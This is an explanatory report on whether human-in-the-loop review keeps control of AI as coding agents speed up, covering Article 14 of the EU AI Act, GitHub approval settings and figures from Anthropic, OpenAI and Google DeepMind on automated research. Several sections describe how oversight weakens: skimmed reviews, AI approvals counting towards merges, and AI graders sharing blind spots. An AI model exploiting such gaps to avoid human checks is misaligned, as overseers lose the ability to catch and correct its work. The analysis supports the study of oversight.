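# Human-in-the-loop oversight of advanced AI: whether keeping people involved preserves control as systems accelerate

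## What human-in-the-loop oversight is, and what it is supposed to do

Human-in-the-loop oversight gives a person a fixed role in an automated system, so that someone can catch its errors before they do harm. For example, a doctor might confirm or reject a diagnosis that software suggests, or a programmer might read a change that an AI system has written and decide whether to accept it. The loop is the cycle in which the system takes in information, acts on it and takes in the result.

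The practice is older than modern AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields. In aviation, the operator must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, a person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the user makes corrections that become training data. Someone who works with an AI agent today may do all three jobs at once, while also trying to do their own work.

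*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight. People have also hoped that a human will bring in ethical considerations and social norms, or will judge an unusual case better than a machine can. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that these hopes are awkward, because companies often build AI systems to do better than human experts and then appoint the same experts to oversee them. Oversight works only if those people can do the job, which gets harder as the systems get faster and their work becomes harder to follow.

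### In, on and out of the loop

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and an employee asks an agent to find and fix the fault.

The shop keeps its program in a repository, a shared store of every version of the code. The agent edits a separate copy, called a branch, rather than the shared version, and then opens a pull request, which submits the proposed changes for review. GitHub, a widely used platform for storing code and working on it together, explains in *About pull requests* that a pull request puts the changed lines, the discussion about them and the results of automated checks in one place. Many of the checks are tests, small programs that run the new code and compare what it does with what it should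 do. In code review, a colleague reads the changed lines, asks questions, requests corrections and eventually approves the change. Merging the change adds it to the shared code, and from there it reaches customers.

If a software team's rules block every merge until a person approves it, that person is in the loop because the system cannot complete the step alone. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, works this way in repositories that require approvals. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the employee who assigned the task does not count towards the required number, so a second person has to review the work. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this rule is meant to keep the review independent.

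An engineer who watches the agent merge its own changes, and can halt it or undo them, is on the loop. If no engineer is watching, people are out of the loop, and the shop learns of a bad change when a customer complains. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) also list human in command, for people who determine what a system does at a high level. At the shop, that would be the manager who decides which parts of the business the agent may work on.

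A company can move between these arrangements by changing a setting. By default, GitHub holds back certain automated jobs on an agent's pull request until a person presses a button, because the jobs may have access to passwords and permissions. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that this protection delays finding out whether the tests pass, and it introduced a setting that removes the wait. Later that year, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let an AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. But where the option is on and only one approval is required, a pull request can meet the requirement without any person having read it.

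The words "in the loop" also hide how much the person contributes. Chiodo and colleagues make this precise with an idea from the theory of computation, the oracle machine: a computer that can pause and put a question to an outside source. Here the outside source is a human being. They count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and they leave out of the count the option of stopping the machine altogether. That yields a scale:

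- In trivial monitoring the machine asks no real questions. The person can let it finish or stop it.
- In endpoint action the machine asks exactly one real question, at the end, and the answer becomes the output.
- In involved interaction there are several real questions, with no limit set in advance.

On this scale, a reviewer at the shop who can only approve or reject the agent's fix does trivial monitoring, even though they are in the loop in the ordinary sense because nothing merges without their approval. A reviewer who picks one of three possible fixes performs an endpoint action. Only a reviewer who repeatedly sends the work back with comments and reads the revisions is fully involved. Chiodo and colleagues think this last kind of involvement has the greatest potential for safety, because the person gets more chances to notice a problem before anything final happens. However, it makes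 the process less predictable, since each further question adds new paths the process might take. It also takes more of the reviewer's time, which a company using agents hopes to save.

### Control and oversight

People often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that this makes it hard to tell whether anyone is supervising a system at all. They define control as action taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight, as they define it, happens either afterwards or through policy and management, and mostly serves to detect failures, repair them and make future ones less likely.

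At the online shop, the rule that denies the agent access to payment records and the approval step before a merge are both controls. A monthly audit of merged changes is oversight, as is an inquiry after customers have paid twice. Oversight that is supposed to prevent harm needs a control to back it up. For example, an alarm that goes off when the agent behaves strangely prevents harm only if someone can then stop the agent.

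The line between control and oversight is not always sharp. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector can be counted as part of the system, controlling what leaves the factory, or as someone outside it who oversees the machines. They leave that choice to management and ask only that management state it clearly. The engineer on the loop does both, overseeing the system while watching it and controlling it when pressing stop.

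The distinction is useful because control and oversight fail in different ways. Human control fails when the system acts too quickly for a person to respond. No one supervises each pulse of a car engine's fuel injection, for example. Engineers set its limits beforehand, which works because they know the system thoroughly. Oversight after the fact fails when nobody detects the error or nobody can reverse it. A bank can often cancel a fraudulent payment it discovers late, but a company cannot recall customer data that an agent has already made public.

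Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision that multiplies three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. As an invented example, suppose the shop's staff examine half of the agent's changes, notice 60 per cent of the faults in those, and repair 90 per cent of the faults they notice. The result is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27 per cent. Even perfect repair would raise it only to 30 per cent, because the staff never notice most of the faults.

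Tests can check the changes that a language model makes to a complex program, and mathematical proof can sometimes guarantee them, but the two hold that watching the changes in real time "is not meaningful", because even the program's own developers often do not understand what a change will affect. They offer this as a judgment, not a measurement, and it applies more to live watching than to an unhurried reading before a merge. Still, a company that says it has a human in the loop should also have to show that the person can supervise the system.

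### Five conditions for a check that works

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, define a person's oversight as effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In plainer words, these are power, understanding, attention and will, though self-control covers somewhat more than attention. This report adds time as a fifth condition and calls review meaningful when the reviewer has all five.

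Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough varies. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. A pseudo-option, such as a stop button that is not connected to anything, does not count. At the shop, a reviewer lacks causal power if they can write objections under a pull request but the merge goes ahead regardless.

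People seem to sense when they have no meaningful choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without one felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel and doesn't show how many errors they catch. Others may still blame them. Chiodo and colleagues use the existing term "moral crumple zone" for the human who absorbs the blame when a system fails. Blaming that person can help a faulty system stay in use.

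Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. The shop's check fails this requirement when the reviewer approves a change because it passed every test, although no test covers refunds and the change has broken them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took similar shortcuts, assuming that code which passed its tests was correct and treating an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

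Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. The oversight then fails even though the person has a working stop button and knows when to press it. A reviewer clicking through the fortieth approval of an afternoon is in the same state. A split-second reaction can still be good oversight, as when someone presses the stop button because a robot is about to hit a colleague.

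An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. A racist overseer of university admissions who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly clearly does not. Conflicting roles are probably a more common problem. A personnel manager who must hire the best candidates and also correct the hiring software for unfairness may find that the two duties conflict. At the shop, the check fails this condition if the reviewer's bonus depends on how many changes go out each month. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and adds that more satisfying work may encourage better intentions, but that designers may not be able to stop someone who means harm.

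Time is not one of the four. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines them, because a person with seconds to respond cannot understand the situation, and an override that exists for a fraction of a second gives no real power. Manheim and Homewood likewise list the case in which harm arrives sooner than a person can understand and react. Time should be counted separately when the subject is acceleration, because a reviewer can be competent, alert and well-meaning, hold a complete veto, and still fail when faster agents produce more work than one person can check. If the shop's agents open 30 pull requests an hour and each takes 20 minutes to read, they create ten hours of reading every hour.

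Sterz and colleagues derive these conditions from conceptual argument. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and they do not specify how much is enough for a given use. They describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed. People have caught errors by automated systems, but they have also accepted wrong outputs and overridden right ones. The conditions are therefore more useful for showing why a particular check is weak than for certifying that one is strong.

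### What European law asks for

The most exact legal statement of the demand for human oversight is *Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

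The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final version of the list with their own conditions, and the last column follows their reading.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Epistemic access |
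| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar | Causal power, self-control |

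Article 14 has little that directly addresses an overseer's intentions, which Sterz and colleagues attribute to the law's focus on actions. Nothing on its list entitles an overseer to enough time for each decision. The list calls for awareness of automation bias, but someone can be aware of that bias and still give in to it, and it is only one of several biases that affect the job. Article 26 does require that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Even so, Article 14 mostly obliges providers to make good oversight possible, which does not guarantee that anyone will exercise it.

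The law goes further for one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. An organisation may not act on a system's match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety legislation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, says the original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. It says their fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential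 services, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds credit assessment and law enforcement. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

The amendments also limit which systems the duties will cover. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. AI used in a product only for convenience, efficiency or automation no longer counts as a safety component, a status that can make a system high-risk. Ordinary software development is not among the high-risk fields, so Article 14 does not legally bind the online shop or its agent, though it usefully describes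 good oversight.

### Safeguard, delay, or a delay worth having

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what human involvement achieves as AI systems speed up. Some regard it as a safeguard because a person with a real veto and enough understanding can stop an error that nobody tested for. Where overseers lack that power or understanding, supporters of this view would give them better tools, training and working conditions. European law rests on this view. Sterz and colleagues lean towards it with reservations. They warn equally against dismissing human oversight and against writing it into law before anyone has made clear what would make it effective.

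Others think human oversight only postpones the loss of control. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most AI development work to AI systems, leaving people to read results and reports and check that the systems are still on task. According to Piper, people don't have enough attention to monitor as many agents as the companies hope to run. On this view, an approval step works only until there is more work than people can review, and then it becomes a formality or disappears.

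One can also accept that human involvement causes delay and want it for that reason. Piper observes that if new generations of models arrived a year apart, each with noticeable but unshocking gains, there would be plenty of time to adapt, change course and make laws. On this view, review has to slow things down for long enough and somebody has to use the time, but the reviewer does not have to catch every error or keep up forever.

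## How much people still do inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors, but sources differ on how much human involvement the term allows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Fortune (2026) uses the term more loosely, for models that build the next generation "with little human intervention". A laboratory where people still make the important decisions could meet Fortune's definition but not Anthropic's, so a company's claim of progress towards recursive self-improvement means little unless it is clear which definition the company is using.

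Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each released figures on how much of their own AI development people still do. The amount varies across three kinds of work: writing code and running experiments, checking the results, and choosing which problems to pursue. Most of the figures cover writing code, but human control depends mainly on checking results and choosing problems.

### Code at Anthropic

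In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts the lines that reach its production systems and attributes them to Claude where its records allow. The company considers the figure conservative because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

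The count measures who produced the text, but producing it is only part of the work. An engineer might spend a morning explaining a change and reject two attempts before accepting the third, and every line of the accepted version would still count as Claude's.

Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since counting lines ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

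That suspicion has good grounds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had examined a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

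A different measure tracks how often Claude finishes a task without the engineer correcting it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that an obscure debugging option was responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would have needed two or three days. But another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, so a session counts as a success if neither the engineer nor the judge notices a fault in the work. Fewer corrections could therefore mean better work, less careful supervision or both.

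### The automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a broader set of statistics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

The first of these is an index that uses a scale of automation levels from the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes it in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At higher levels it assists, then collaborates, then leads. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise, and at AL5 it works without human involvement.

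Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the collaboration level or higher. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

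So Claude both collected and graded the evidence of its own contribution. Separating the two steps guards against some mistakes, but models of the same family may share blind spots, such as accepting a confidently written summary as proof that an agent did the work. Written records also omit much of what people do, such as a conversation in a corridor that ends a bad project. The jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent may partly reflect where the scale divides "collaborates" from "leads". If many kinds of task were already close to that line, a modest improvement in the models would have moved them all across it at once.

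The scale also doesn't measure who makes the final decision. An agent can lead a task at AL4 but still need a person's approval to merge the result, in which case a person remains in the loop. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors so they can monitor these statistics.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

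More code and more automation do not necessarily produce better models sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to find out whether they have done so at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

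METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks and relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the figure fell to 1.4 once METR included other companies' models.

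METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the material METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence would not have settled the matter.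 Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

It matters how close the figure is to two because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses this threshold when progress is running, or about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads its findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

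Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. A threshold is supposed to make people stop and reconsider, which is hard to do on time when measurement is so imprecise that a company may learn only months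 later that it has crossed it.

### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI has measured what its researchers delegate to agents. According to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

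By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time for each person's eight hours of work. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

An agent can run for hours without achieving anything, so OpenAI also had an AI classifier sort agents' tasks by how long a person would have needed and judge whether the agents succeeded. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may well include those where errors are hardest to spot.

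OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). By then, agents needed no intervention to finish 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model to produce answers). Researchers still complained of bad code and faulty analysis.

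The 46 per cent success rate covers only tasks that researchers thought worth delegating. The rate could be lower on other tasks. But people tend to give an agent harder tasks as they come to trust it. If that happened here, the rise from 23 per cent understates how much the agents improved.

OpenAI also noticed that fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help. Attendance at several teams' help sessions fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This saves time, but a colleague who helps fix an experiment also sees how it is set up and may ask why. No company counts such conversations as oversight, and their disappearance would not show up in any of these statistics.

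### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave a more sober account in October 2026. It found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

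Google DeepMind's 88 per cent is compatible with Anthropic's 80 per cent because the two figures describe different parts of the same job. If an engineer directs an agent through a change and the agent types all of it, the code counts as AI-written under Anthropic's measure, and the change counts as needing a person under Google DeepMind's. People may also have reviewed the changes outside the 88 per cent, because a person can approve work without having steered it.

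A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps to build its successors. His account seems to differ from the October figures, but both may have been accurate when given, since the company had released more models by the time the interview came out on 29 November. The October figures remain the better guide to what people do there, because a measured trend is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview.

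### Which human jobs are shrinking

Figures from all three companies show people writing less of the code, and those from Anthropic and OpenAI also show agents running more of the experiments.

Engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct and review, so they probably spend more of their day checking code than they used to. But they almost certainly give each line less attention. If an engineer used to review code for one hour a day and the amount of code grows eightfold, reviewing it all with the same care and at the same speed would take the entire eight-hour day. With less time, the engineer would have to read each change less closely, or the company would need more reviewers or some other kind of check.

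People's role in setting direction has changed least. OpenAI says people there still choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and when to enlarge, halt or release a system. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weaker evidence that people still make these decisions than it seems, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. A measure based on the volume of text would miss a shift in who makes such decisions.

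### Why faster agents put pressure on review

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, describes how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let the original process take one unit of time, and let *r* be the share that stays at its old speed. The remaining share, 1 − *r*, becomes *s* times faster, so it now takes (1 − *r*)/*s*. The new total is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*, and the overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

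speed-up = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*)

A hypothetical project used to take 100 hours, including 20 hours of human review. If agents do the other 80 hours of work 50 times faster, in 1.6 hours, the project takes 21.6 hours, which is about 4.6 times faster than before. However fast the agents get, the speed-up can't reach 5 times while review still takes 20 hours.

| Hours of review | Speed of the remaining work | New total | Overall speed-up | Review's share of the new total |
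|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 times faster | 21.6 hours | 4.6 times | 93% |
| 20 | 100 times faster | 20.8 hours | 4.8 times | 96% |
| 5 | 50 times faster | 6.6 hours | 15.2 times | 76% |

Once agents are this fast, doubling their speed again saves the company almost no time, while cutting review from 20 hours to 5 makes the whole project about three times faster. A manager who wants to beat a rival will therefore look first at cutting review, and that incentive grows as agents improve. This can happen even if managers think review is useful, as long as it is the largest item left on the schedule.

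In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cites Amdahl's law and says that human code review became a new bottleneck as more code moved through the organisation. It responded in part by adding an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they can be merged.

The formula counts the hours spent on review but not how thorough the review is. A company could get from 20 hours to 5 by hiring four times as many reviewers to work in parallel, and each change would get as much attention as before. It could also tell its existing reviewers to skim, which costs less and gives the same result in the formula. Skimming saves 15 hours in this example, but the company can still lose time overall if skimming lets through a fault that takes 20 hours to repair. The company bears that loss only if it does the repair itself. If the fault leaks customers' data, much of the harm falls on people who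 had no say in how long the review took.

Amdahl's law also helps explain a dispute over how much Anthropic's staff would have to speed up to double the company's overall progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, takes that to mean about a fortyfold speed-up of labour, and guesses that fivefold would be enough. Under the simple formula, a fortyfold speed-up doubles overall progress if labour accounts for about 51 per cent of the original time, and a fivefold speed-up does so if labour accounts for 62.5 per cent. Both sides use more complicated reasoning, but the formula shows how a modest disagreement about bottlenecks, such as waiting for computing power, leads to a large one about how close the laboratories are to much faster progress. METR's later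 estimate that progress had already doubled, mostly because of AI, fits Redwood Research's guess better, unless Anthropic's staff had become far faster by October than they thought they were in March.

### Whether people will keep the better judgment

Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at choosing problems, judging which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. If that remains true, people will keep an important role however much of the other work they hand over.

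In Anthropic's own experiments, AI does very well once somebody has set the goal. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code was and do not carry over to real training.

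A second experiment left more to the agents. Anthropic gave them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents did not have to exercise the kind of judgment in dispute, which is deciding whether a problem is worth solving and what would count as solving it.

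Anthropic has tried to test that judgment more directly. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, all from real sessions between January and March 2026. Various Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that moment. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, then decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

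Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. To check the judge for bias, the company ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of those cases.

A rough calculation combines the two results. If the 20 per cent also applies to Mythos Preview, the model would win more than half of all comparisons only if at least 68 per cent of a researcher's decisions were detours. That seems unlikely for competent researchers, so the experiment does not show that Claude has better judgment overall. It does show that Claude improved on hard cases in less than half a year, and it suggests that a model could be useful as a second opinion. But researchers do not know at the time that they are taking a detour, so they would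 still need judgment to recognise when to follow the model's advice.

Anthropic doubts that the human advantage will last. It argues that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It also suspects that AI systems will eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes, but concedes that nobody knows whether current training methods can produce such judgment. Explaining jokes is a weak precedent, because anyone can tell within seconds whether an explanation is right, whereas it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Models therefore have far less feedback on research taste to learn from, though so do human researchers.

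Even if people stay better than AI at choosing directions, each person will be directing far more work than before and will not have seen most of it. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

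## Reviewing AI-written code at software companies

Ordinary software companies use the same kinds of coding agents as the AI laboratories, and their employees are most likely to look closely at an agent's work when they review a pull request.

In the online shop example, the agent might open a pull request titled "Fix refunds for discounted orders". The reviewer sees a diff, which marks the lines the agent removed and added. Before judging them, the reviewer has to work out what the change should do from the title, the agent's description and the complaint that started the work. They then read the new lines and check that the code would do this, even in cases the agent may have overlooked, such as an order the customer has already partly returned. This often means opening files the agent didn't change, because a fault can lie in how the new code works with the old. If the reviewer asks for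 corrections, they have to read the next version too.

Working out the intent behind code can take longer than reading it. If a colleague wrote the code, the reviewer can ask why one step comes before another, and the colleague will usually remember. An AI agent can also explain its code, but the explanation may be wrong, and the employee who assigned the task may know no more about the code than the reviewer.

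### What review was for before AI

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, traces formal code review to a 1976 paper by Michael Fagan on code inspections at IBM. Fagan's process had six stages, from planning to follow-up, and took up to 3 per cent of a project's total effort, which people then considered high. In the lighter modern version, a colleague reads the diff when they have time. Developers at large organisations now spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on reviews, and authors often wait more than a day for useful comments.

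Researchers who studied code review at Microsoft and Google described four purposes: finding faults, keeping the code in a common style, spreading knowledge of it, and keeping the team aware of changes. Review also assigns responsibility, because a second named person has accepted the change.

Reviewers may not be especially good at finding faults, which most teams would rank as the main purpose of code review. Monperrus cites one study at Microsoft in which most comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent, and another which concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. But counting comments is a poor way to judge reviews, because a single comment that stops a company from charging customers twice could justify a year of reviewing, even if thirty others are about variable names. Programmers may also write more carefully when they expect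 a colleague to read their code.

### More code, but little more finished software

The largest study of how AI affects this process is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. It uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include saved code changes, pull requests, calendar meetings and progress on tasks in Jira, a program for managing work. The records also show when each firm began using AI coding tools.

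Chen and Stratton estimated the effect of those tools using difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March, and its pull requests rise from 100 a month to 140 by summer. Over the same period, a similar firm that adopts agents in autumn goes from 100 to 110. The second firm's increase suggests that the first would have gained 10 pull requests a month without agents, so the estimated effect of agents is the other 30. Chen and Stratton made such comparisons across hundreds of firms that adopted agents at different times.

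The method works only if the firms would have followed similar paths without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and small trials delay adoption much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to adopt agents just as they began an ambitious new product, since the harder work might itself slow review.

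The 14 November revision of the paper uses data up to August 2026 from 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. Its estimates for agents are larger than those in the August version. The figures in the right-hand column below come from a blog post summarising the new results by the software developer Chris Woodruff, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| After a firm adopts AI agents | August version | November version |
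|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | up 30% | up 44% |
| Pull requests | up 23% | up 35.7% |
| Jira tasks finished | no significant change, and a rise of more than 12% ruled out | up 13.7%, of borderline statistical significance |

A task counts as finished once the code is in use, so the last row is the closest of the three to what customers receive. In August, a fair summary of the study was that firms produced more code but shipped no more software. Going by the November figures, firms may be finishing somewhat more work, though the increase is much smaller than the growth in code. Larger tasks could have hidden some of the gain, but Chen and Stratton estimated how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average. The older AI assistants, which suggest code while a person types, had much smaller effects. In the August version, the estimated increase in pull requests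 from these assistants was 5 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

Review accounted for much of the difference. By Woodruff's account of the November version, the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1 per cent. The wait for a reviewer to start grew by 59.9 per cent, and the review itself took 58.5 per cent longer. Reviewers wrote 38.6 per cent more comments per change. According to the August version, they also sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

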